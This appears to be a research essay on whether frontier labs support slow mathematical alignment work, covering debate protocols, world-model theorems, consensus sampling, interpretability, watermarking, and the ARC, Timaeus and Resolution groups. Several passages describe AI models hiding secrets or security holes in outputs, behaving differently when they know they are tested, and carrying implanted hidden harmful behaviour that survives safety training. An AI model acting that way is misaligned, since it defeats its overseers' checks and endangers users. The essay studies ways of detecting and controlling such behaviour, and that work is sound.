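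Irving's explanation is his impression of former colleagues, and he offers no survey of what they believe. It suggests that lab researchers might change their minds if a method that had worked on several generations of models failed on a stronger one in a way theorists had already described, because that is the kind of evidence they trust. Obfuscated arguments could cause such a failure once models can sustain a long debate.

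## Mathematical and long-term research that labs did support

Frontier labs have paid for some of the research that, according to the structural explanation, they shut out. Google DeepMind has published proofs about debate and about agents, Anthropic has spent years studying how neural networks work internally, and OpenAI hired a complexity theorist. Some of this work was slow without being mathematical, and some was the reverse, so comparing the cases may help to show which trait is the bigger handicap.

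### Proofs about debate at Google DeepMind

The original result on debate assumed perfect debaters. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaced them with debaters of limited computing power. It proved that two such debaters can settle the outcome of any computation that finishes in a reasonable time, while asking a human judge only a fixed number of questions. If a model drafted a legal contract, the judge would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the proof requires that the debaters can write out the whole argument in enough detail for a patient person to check every step.

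Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to remove that requirement without letting a dishonest debater win by obfuscation. In their protocol, Alice answers a question and splits her argument into q smaller claims. Bob estimates the probability that each claim is true, without having to say which one is false. Alice picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until a human can judge what is left. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong. The rewards grow each round.

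Suppose that one of Alice's q claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can now give each claim a 1/q chance of being false, whereas in the original debate he had to guess. Alice gains only if she can find a claim for which that estimate is badly off, and she doesn't know which claim is false either.

Bob could also use this method to cast doubt on good arguments, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ · ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works and the majority decides, it would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one error would be enough, so ρ would be 50.

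The main theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debaters break a claim down. If Alice knows the answer to every claim that might come up, and her argument is ρ-stable, she has a strategy whose expected reward against any Bob is at least

1/ρ^(d+1).

The second part needs neither condition. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward to at most

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

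where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more.

When ρ is 4 and d is 3, an honest and well-informed Alice earns at least 1/256, or about 0.0039, while an Alice who is right only 60% of the time earns at most about 0.0023 plus η. A lab that trained two models this way could therefore use Alice's average reward to check whether the training had worked. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the method to train a model that writes software. Alice would have to supply enough tests to make her code convincing to Bob, even if he was unsure about each test. If she hid a bug that neither of them could find, Bob could rate her claims as improbable.

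The guarantee is still far from practical. Bob's effort grows in proportion to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. In the example, with ten claims per round and η at 0.0004, that comes to roughly 6 × 10^17 steps per bit, and Bob may have to consult Alice at any of them. A trained model might manage with much less, but the theorem doesn't promise it.

The protocol also doesn't work for every honest argument. In the debate about the factors of a 600-digit number, each round splits the candidates into two halves, and an error about either half changes the answer. This means ρ is 2, and the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, so the guaranteed reward for honesty is about 1 in 2^1001, far too small to detect. The protocol would therefore reject both true and false arguments of this kind. This is presumably part of why Irving still says the obfuscated arguments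 problem has no good solution.

The work continued in October 2026 with *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simpler protocol. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which loses her the debate, or picks one of her claims at random, using probabilities he can calculate. In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the studies Alice counts as favourable must be wrong, so a random pick finds an error at least a quarter of the time. If each claim rests on 99 others, three levels deep, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims at the lowest level. One random path down has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, so 300 paths would catch a lie about 99% of the time. Unlike the 2025 protocol, this one makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other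 does, and on every question rather than on average.

All three people who wrote the 2023 paper worked at DeepMind. Two of the six who wrote the prover-estimator paper did, and so did one of the four who wrote the latest paper. Irving had moved to the AI Security Institute before the prover-estimator paper, and the newcomers from outside DeepMind were at universities. Three of these university researchers found and fixed an error in the prover-estimator paper's main theorem, which had defined stability incorrectly. DeepMind clearly tolerates this research, but most of the people doing it now work elsewhere, and the lab had too few people on it to catch a serious mistake.

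Other theorists have started to build on the proofs and to question them. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi of MIT doubt that developers can count on having two equally able models, one of them truthful. They show how a single untrusted model can prove its answer to a much weaker checker, provided the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong.

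Some people would not count debate as an exception. A commenter on *PSA* pointed out that debate is a way to generate rewards for training, and that good rewards do not make a system aligned without further assumptions. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns how much the mathematics would achieve, whereas the structural explanation predicts that a lab would not pay for such proofs.

### Theorems about world models

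A second group at DeepMind has proved theorems closer to agent foundations. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) showed that an agent that copes with enough changes to its surroundings must have learned what causes what in them. The paper received an honourable mention at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, according to the Causal Incentives Working Group. In May 2024, only two of the working group's 13 members, Richens and Everitt, worked at DeepMind.

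They followed it with a related result. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that people can give any goal made up of as many as n steps. It succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. The world it acts in has a finite number of states, all of them visible and reachable, and its rules never change. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, then anyone who can watch how the agent responds to different goals can estimate P with an error of at most

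√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If a transition happens half the time, its probability P can be estimated to within about 7.5 percentage points from an agent that handles 101 steps with δ at 10%.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and a robot must try it 100 times. Its first move must commit it to one of two outcomes, either that the door opens at most 30 times or that it opens more often. A competent robot will choose the more likely outcome. Repeating the choice with different thresholds shows where the robot switches, which reveals roughly how often the door opens.

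A lab could in principle use this theorem to extract a model of the world from an agent whose internals it can't read, and use the model to check the agent's plans. So far Richens and colleagues have tried the extraction only in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions, where it worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one. It does not apply to agents that optimise only for the next step.

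All four people who wrote *General agents contain world models* (2025) worked at DeepMind, and one of them, Richens, is on its alignment team. The paper cites John Wentworth's discussion of a 1970 theorem that supposedly proved that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. Under that theorem's definition, a controller that did the same thing in every situation could count as a model. So at least some lab researchers read the agent foundations literature and can improve on results that its proponents care about. The 2025 paper left open what happens when the agent can't see everything, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) takes up that case.

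### Consensus sampling

OpenAI's contribution is smaller. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) has three authors, one at OpenAI and the others at MIT and Tel Aviv University. It starts from the fact that a model can hide a secret in a picture, or a security hole in a program, so well that even a superintelligent inspector could not find it by examining the output. But if other models would almost never have produced that output, the hidden content can be detected from the probabilities they assign to the output.

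Their method takes k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody needs to know which. It draws an output from one model at random and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities)/(average of all k probabilities).

Suppose that two of three models are safe. If the models give an output probabilities of 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.4%, the procedure accepts it 92% of the time. If one model gives it a probability of 3% and the others give it 0.01% and 0.02%, the procedure accepts it only about 1.5% of the time. If the procedure accepts no output in R tries, it declines to answer. The chance that it gives an unsafe answer is at most R times the average chance for the two safest models. An answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a secret, which is four bits if R is 15.

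But the procedure may decline to answer too often. With R at 15, it declines about 0.5% of the time if each draw has a 30% chance of passing, but 86% of the time if the chance is 1%. Even harmless models can overlap very little, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. A month later, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changed the last step so that the procedure sometimes returns a candidate it has already rejected instead of giving no answer. The method also works best with models that different developers built independently, and a company would find it hard to get its rivals' models to check every answer it sells.

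### Interpretability at Anthropic

Anthropic's interpretability programme is the best example of slow research that is mostly not mathematical. Co-founder Chris Olah has led it since it began in 2021, the year the company was founded. Its first major paper, published that December, analysed language models with no more than two layers, which were useless as products. In 2022 the team used toy networks to explain how a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. In October 2023 the team separated the activity of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 parts, many of which people could interpret.

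In May 2024, Anthropic's interpretability programme examined a commercial model for the first time and found millions of features, internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet. For about a day, the public could talk to a version in which the team had strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model kept bringing up the bridge, which demonstrated the method but did not improve the model. Anthropic first included interpretability tests in a new model's system card in September 2025, when Jack Lindsey's team examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

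The programme first changed a public model, and only briefly, about two and a half years after its first major paper. It first contributed to a safety assessment nearly four years after that paper. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 anyway, so the research has not clearly altered a decision. Sparse autoencoders also did no better in those tests than a much simpler method, so much of the slow work may not have been necessary for that result.

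Anthropic was willing to wait for the programme's long-term benefits, but the team still published a striking result every few months to a year. Even people with no training in the subject could enjoy the bridge demonstration. The programme would have passed the six-month reviews in the invented example fairly easily. It was also led by a founder and studied the kind of model the company built. People still disagree about whether the original aim of fully understanding a network was ever realistic, but Anthropic kept funding the work despite that disagreement.

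### A watermark that OpenAI did not release

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave to work on safety at OpenAI in the summer of 2022. By November he had a way to mark text so that software could recognise it as ChatGPT's, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner had built a prototype. In *this is fine*, the blogger Zvi credits the two with largely solving the problem.

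A language model gives each possible next word i a probability p(i) and then picks one at random. Aaronson's scheme uses a secret key and the previous few words to compute a number r(i) between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and picks the word with the largest value of

r(i)^(1/p(i)).

Suppose that one word has a probability of 75% and the number 0.3, and another has a probability of 25% and the number 0.9. Their values are about 0.20 and 0.66, so the model writes the second word. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, and each word still appears with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the quality of the text doesn't drop.

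Someone with the key can recompute r for every word in a text and add up ln(1/(1 − r)). Ordinary text averages 1 per word. Watermarked text averages 1.5 per word if the model was choosing between two equally likely words each time. Over 100 such choices, watermarked text totals about 150 and ordinary text about 100, while chance typically moves the total by only about 10. A word adds no evidence if it was the only plausible choice.

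OpenAI's staff argued for about two years over whether to release the watermark, which had been ready for about a year by August 2024. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024) quotes these details from The Wall Street Journal, which also reported that the watermark was 99.9% effective. In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, according to *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024). But almost 30% of ChatGPT's users told the company they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports.

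OpenAI also gave technical reasons. Anyone can defeat the watermark by asking another model to reword the text. The company worried about the watermark's effect on people who don't write English as a first language, according to *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT Watermarking System Amid Internal Disagreements*. These real drawbacks make it hard to tell how much the fear of losing users mattered.

Nobody stopped Aaronson from doing the mathematics, and product concerns affected only whether OpenAI used it. Refusing to use such work could still discourage later research if a lab's theorists come to expect it to reject safety methods that annoy customers or cost a lot to run.

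In a lecture that November, Aaronson recalled that Ilya Sutskever praised the watermarking work but kept asking for something deeper, such as a mathematical definition of an AI that loves humanity. Aaronson said it was hard to make progress on questions that large. The lab's chief scientist wanted foundational theory, and a distinguished theorist was free to attempt it, but he produced a quick, practical tool instead. This is limited evidence, though, because it concerns one visitor on leave, who could not be expected to answer such a question in a year or two.

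### Slowness compared with mathematics

The table sorts the cases by how long the research takes to yield something a lab could use.

| | Mathematical | Empirical |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Google DeepMind's theorems about debate and world models. A few researchers, no known use in a released model. | Anthropic's interpretability programme. A whole team, first used in a pre-release assessment after nearly four years. |
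| Fast | OpenAI's watermark, which worked within months but stayed unreleased. Consensus sampling, with one OpenAI researcher. | Most lab safety research, including the training of Sparrow. |

Anthropic expanded its interpretability team, whereas we would expect it to have cut the team long before 2025 if slowness were the main obstacle. Mathematical work also continued, but on a much smaller scale. This suggests that being mathematical was a bigger obstacle than being slow, which fits the learned-experience explanation better than one based on deadlines. It would also fit a legibility filter, because an executive could see within a minute that the bridge demonstration worked but would have to rely on a specialist to judge the value of Li and colleagues' new protocol.

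All of these projects produced publishable or working results along the way and concerned systems at least loosely like the ones labs build. Several had a senior supporter, such as Olah, Sutskever or, until he left DeepMind, Irving. The world-model theorems had no obvious senior supporter, so one may not always be necessary.

DeepMind was also more patient than the lab in the hypothetical example. About 19 months passed between the first two debate papers, and about 16 between the two papers on world models. A lab that cancelled projects after two six-month reviews without a new paper would have ended both lines of research, unless it counted unpublished progress or the researchers' other papers.

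So labs do not shut out all slow mathematics. A defender of the structural explanation can reply that labs tolerate a few theorists but never assign enough people to carry out a research agenda, and the numbers mostly support this. The six papers on debate, world models and consensus sampling have eight authors from frontier labs between them, and those eight may have spent much of their time on other things. By comparison, Google DeepMind's alignment and frontier safety teams had 30 to 50 people in 2024, not counting those who worked on present-day safety, according to a reply in the comments on *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*.

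DeepMind's hiring suggests that the proportion is unlikely to rise soon. Its advert for the safety team, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, lists five priorities, including interpretability and amplified oversight (DeepMind's term for scalable oversight, which covers debate), but not mathematical theory. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that a researcher has to be "a fairly skilled engineer", though candidates may use AI coding agents in the engineering interviews. They expect the team to spend a growing share of its effort on putting its research into practice. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say the team already focuses more on "landing things in production".

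But a small staff doesn't prove that the organisation is at fault. A lab might hire few theorists because it gives each theoretical idea a small chance of success, or because it prefers to leave theory to universities. Farquhar and Shah say that the team often has ideas that gain little from being pursued inside a lab and may be better done elsewhere, and that staff can advise outsiders on them. They also report strong support from DeepMind's leaders and say that conceptual arguments about future systems drive much of their work, including debate. This suggests that the team's managers don't only want quick results on current models.

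The next step in the theory of debate may be a better test of whether labs will support slow mathematical research. Li and colleagues prove that their protocol is about as efficient as any can be if theorists treat human judgement as a black box, which they can query but know nothing about. Going further will require assumptions about how people judge that are realistic and precise enough to use in a proof. Finding them could take years without a publishable theorem, and no mathematician at a frontier lab has yet had to ask for that much time.

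## What independent theory groups achieved without these pressures

Theorists outside the frontier labs have been able to spend years on problems that might never yield a publishable theorem. If the labs' working practices are the main obstacle to mathematical alignment research, the same ideas should do better in organisations that have no products to ship. Two independent groups now have enough results to test this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest such group, announced in January 2024 that it was moving most of its effort from technical research to policy and public communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

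### ARC's attempt to beat random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use heuristic arguments to estimate the risk of catastrophes too rare to appear in testing. *Competing with sampling*, an ARC paper, gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three things go wrong at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Measuring that risk with random tests would take about 10^18 of them. Someone who inferred from the model's internals that the three failures were independent could measure each one separately, with about three million tests in all, and multiply the results. This is a simple heuristic argument, which, unlike a proof, can rest on an unproven assumption such as the independence of the failures.

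ARC does not expect people to read such an argument for a real network. The argument could be as large as the network itself, so an algorithm would have to find it and calculate with it.

Until 2025 ARC had no particular standard for how accurate its estimates should be. It then set out to make them at least as accurate as estimates from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, wrote that year that the group was making its fastest progress since he first interned there in 2022, mostly because of this more concrete goal.

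A single artificial neuron shows how to estimate an average without samples. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If the input to such a neuron follows a standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.06.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this kind of calculation to whole networks. They describe the activity in each layer by its averages, its variances and the correlations among groups of neurons, then work out how the next layer changes these. In a network with n neurons per layer, the computing needed for a typical error of ε grows in proportion to

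sampling: n²/ε²

ARC's best algorithm: n/ε².

The proof covers networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers, when n is large and ε is no more than about 1/n.

In experiments with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, ARC's method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling did for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, but with eight the most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling. The method was especially accurate for rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computing as 5,695 samples, which would almost certainly include no such event.

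This is solid progress on the problem the Alignment Research Center (ARC) chose, but a network with random weights does nothing useful. ARC studies such networks because they are the "base case" for any theory of trained ones, according to its paper *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to copy another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method.

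The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made much less progress on trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC can explain almost exactly why one with 10 parameters makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. The largest network it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and a model with a trillion parameters would be about 30 billion times as large. In a network with 432 parameters, ARC worked out what several neurons do but could not turn this into an estimate as good as one from sampling.

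In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer, who worked on the random-network result, describes the gaps in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work. ARC plans to watch a network as it trains, record the structure that training adds, and use this record to improve its estimates. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". ARC has spent little time on how to handle real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT, or define the behaviour it would train a model towards. It also hopes to detect when a model performs well for the wrong reasons, but Winer cannot say how that would work and suspects that his colleagues can't either.

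Even if every network has a good explanation, ARC still has to find it with a reasonable amount of work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi points out that similar doubts would seem to rule out ordinary training, yet training somehow learns a general rule about falling objects instead of separate facts about apples and pears. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, hopes that finding an explanation will not be much harder than training the network. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance of this at less than 50-50.

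ARC's history gives the structural explanation some support. Christiano and two colleagues introduced the method behind the 2026 result in an appendix to a 2022 paper, and ARC needed about three years to make it competitive with sampling. According to a talk on *Low probability estimation*, its researchers spent part of that time estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models, then moved to simpler random networks. A researcher would have struggled to justify that move under the two-week rule of Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

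But ARC's work also sped up once its researchers adopted a numerical target, which no product manager had required. Some of what looks like a legibility filter at labs may therefore be a sensible way to do research, provided people have enough time to find the right target.

### What Timaeus measures

Singular learning theory describes how far a trained network's parameters can move before the network performs worse. Some nearby parameter settings have a loss (error on the training data) at most ε higher than the trained network's. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

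Suppose a model has two parameters, and moving them by a and b from their trained values raises the loss by a² + b². The settings that raise the loss by at most ε form a disc of area πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If b has no effect and the loss rises by only a², these settings form a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Both models have two parameters, but the second is simpler under the theory because one of its parameters has no effect. In general, λ is at most half the number of parameters, and often less, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians.

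Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large network, so researchers shift the parameters at random and record how much the loss rises. The estimate, as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) defines it, is

nβ · (average loss at nearby settings − loss of the trained network),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the random shifts favour settings with low loss. If nβ is 1,000 and the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.05, the estimate is 50.

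The measurement could matter for alignment because two networks may do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. *Patterning* (2026) explains that among solutions with equal loss, the theory's ideal learner prefers the one with the smaller λ. Someone who could predict that preference, or choose training data to change it, might stop a network from settling on a dangerous solution.

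Timaeus has developed measurements, called susceptibilities, to connect the training data with what a network learns. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) sets out the mathematics, and *Structural Inference* (Baker et al., 2026) applies it to a language model with three million parameters. Baker et al. estimated how each part of the model would respond to slightly more computer code or legal text in the training data, and the pattern of responses separated groups of components that do different jobs.

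Researchers have applied the learning coefficient and related methods to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model (which scores other models' answers), according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). Timaeus had already claimed in its review of 2024 that scaling its techniques to billions of parameters had removed its main worries about whether they were practical.

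Running these calculations on a large model is easier than showing that they reveal something true. At the billion-parameter scale, researchers had no independently identified mechanism to compare their results with. They also had not distinguished the coefficient from the Fisher information, an established measure of how much each parameter matters, so it was unclear how much the new theory added. *Math for AI safety* describes the tens of thousands of structures found in a billion-parameter model only as candidates.

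Timaeus has applied its methods to far larger networks than ARC has because its goal is less demanding. ARC wants an explanation precise enough to replace sampling, and has not achieved that for a network with 432 parameters.

### Why neither group has changed frontier models

In their June 2026 announcement, the founders of Resolution wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". Several of the founders came from Timaeus, so the criticism included their own work. It also helped their case for a new and larger organisation.

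Independent theorists, who never had to worry about a product launch, have proved interesting theorems with no known use in a released model, and so have Google DeepMind's few theorists. This counts against a simple version of the structural explanation, because freedom from the labs' pressures has not been enough to produce theorems with a known use.

Weak ideas would explain this, but so would small teams. The *Heuristic explanations* entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts the number of full-time staff on that agenda at between one and ten. The estimate is rough, since the review describes its writers as non-specialists who spent only about two hours on each entry. A group of that size would find it hard to build and test software for a frontier model even if it had the right theory. But a larger group might not have understood the network with 432 parameters either,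 since ARC seems to lack an idea there rather than engineers.

ARC has not yet explained networks that anyone can download, so its difficulties cannot be due to a lack of access to frontier models either. Access matters more for Timaeus, which has had to rely on openly available models. Access may also get harder, as Resolution's founders expect some labs to refuse to share their best models with outside groups that don't invest heavily in security.

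Five years is also a short time in mathematics. Even Shannon took about nine to develop information theory, and ARC only settled on its current goal in 2025. However, the same defence could be made of any agenda, so it will become weaker if the next few years bring no progress on trained networks.

Finally, funders may select research by the same criteria as lab managers. If they do, independent groups face the same pressure as labs and are a poor comparison. For 2025, Timaeus planned to focus on techniques that could affect current and near-future frontier models. It may have chosen this because it expected superintelligence soon, but a group that needed to impress donors would probably have made a similar choice.

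The record so far doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Money should help if the teams were too small or their funders too impatient, but much less if the ideas are weak. Two recent programmes may provide some evidence.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a UK fund that OpenAI helped to pay for, has grown from over £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to over £27 million. Its other backers include governments, charities and Anthropic. It offers grants of up to £1 million, and occasionally more. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

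The institute doesn't break the projects down into theory and experiments in that announcement. It says they cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and describes three of them. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems, which is mostly theoretical. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, so their project combines theory with experiments. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. These three were chosen to show the fund's range, so they are weak evidence about the other 57.

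ARC acknowledges the fund's support for the work on random networks, so the fund has already contributed to one theoretical result. It probably deserves little credit for the main idea, because ARC reported a working demonstration and a sketch of the proof in 2025, before the institute announced the grants in February 2026.

The institute judged applications partly on feasibility and "actionability". These criteria could exclude a ten-year agenda with no obvious use, although they did not exclude ARC. Spreading the money over 60 projects is also a better way to bring new people into the field than to test whether a large team could finish one agenda.

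### Resolution

Resolution is closer to that test. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has given it $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Neither condition involves research results, so for now its theorists should be better protected than lab staff from demands for quick success.

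That protection may not last. The founders intend to raise much more money from other sources once they have shown that their approach works, and other donors may want results they can understand.

Resolution's founders hope to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. They list five areas of interest:

- scalable oversight, including the complexity theory of debate
- learning theory, including singular learning theory
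- heuristic arguments
- game theory, under which they place agent foundations
- "personas", or simple patterns in how a model behaves

The founders will begin with only some of these areas. A director will run each one, with substantial freedom over its research, culture and hiring. The founders think sharing a building will let researchers in different areas solve problems for each other. For example, learning theorists might show whether ordinary training can ever reach the honest behaviour that a theorem about debate predicts.

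The launch and grant announcements contain plans and job adverts but no new research. Resolution also began with researchers from Timaeus and the AI Security Institute, and its founders admit that they may compete with other groups for the few experienced people. They do not plan to hire people who still need much supervision. Some of its growth may therefore move theorists between organisations without increasing their number.

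Coefficient Giving had doubted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agenda in 2016, but it confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. So funders can be persuaded to back theory on a large scale, although the founders' reputations or their plan to automate much of the research may have persuaded this one.

Jack Clark, who co-founded the frontier lab Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 461*, that organisations like this one improve the chance of finding the better alignment techniques that AI developers will need. His welcome fits the division-of-labour explanation better than the view that labs think the theory is worthless. But praise is easy to give, and he did not promise that Anthropic would use the results.

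If Resolution fails, that would be stronger evidence against these ideas than the record of the earlier, smaller groups, but not conclusive, since the founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to work. If it succeeds, the success would be hard to attribute to freedom from lab pressures alone, because Resolution will also have more money, more engineers and better AI tools than those groups had.

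### The reasons people gave for moving

Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 to work on theory and founded ARC that year. His reasons for returning in 2026 have more to do with the alignment problem than with the labs. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Developers might then delay for months or years, but they would spend much of that time on emergencies. He therefore wants theorists to do some of the thinking in advance.

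He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He considers this an exceptional opportunity and thinks the safety community undervalues such work. But a lab manager who agreed with his figures could turn down a similar project without being short-sighted, because it would probably miss its main goals.

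Irving and his cofounders at Resolution blame the labs, where they expected urgent work to pull them away from theory. Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to join Timaeus. That post gave him more freedom than almost any lab would, so his move suggests that alignment theorists may need colleagues working on the same problem as well as protection from deadlines.

Theorists have also moved to labs. Boaz Barak, a complexity theorist at Harvard, joined OpenAI in 2024 and helped to train models to reason about safety rules before they answer. Evan Hubinger went from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to Anthropic in 2023. He then led experiments in which researchers gave models hidden harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. Their careers alone could fit either explanation. The labs may have steered them towards experiments, as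 the structural explanation predicts, or they may have understood the theory well and decided that experiments were more useful, which would support the quality explanation.

Such moves are weak evidence. There are only a handful of them, and founders need donations and employees need their jobs, so both have reasons to describe their choices favourably. People who stayed where they were or left the field rarely publish their reasons.

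Christiano's account is more useful than most because it includes a prediction. He writes that if ARC's approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which would be some time in 2027. The network with 432 parameters would be a natural test, since ARC has said it would consider an estimate matching random sampling there "a major research breakthrough".

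## Whether automated mathematics removes the obstacle

AI systems have recently become good at proving theorems, so ARC and other theory groups may make faster progress than their history suggests. This matters for the structural explanation, which depends on mathematics being slow. If a model can finish a two-year proof in an afternoon, the researcher no longer has to go through four six-monthly reviews without results.

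### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. The company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May it published an AI-generated disproof of a well-known conjecture in geometry, and later a further selection of results, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, one of seven problems with a $1 million prize each. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

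On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had set the model roughly 4,000 problems and that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average excludes the problems the model failed to solve. If it used as much computing on each of those, the total would be about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per solved problem, still far less than a year of a mathematician's time.

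OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland answered that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports Lean versions for 300 main results among 719 manuscripts, or about 42%. The share is lower when counted by problem, at 127 of the 372, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

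OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day, leaving 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) points out that none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 others. These numbers don't give an error rate, because hardly anyone could have read the papers in that time. Sutherland expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the proofs without Lean versions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that view, and the 42% figure, at the end of November.

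People still need to check a proof written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The article also reports that OpenAI claimed on 26 October to have a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of physics. OpenAI is withholding that proof while five physicists check whether it is correct.

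So machines can now settle some precisely stated open problems in hours, though people still need months or years to digest the answers.

### Why a lab paid for this mathematics

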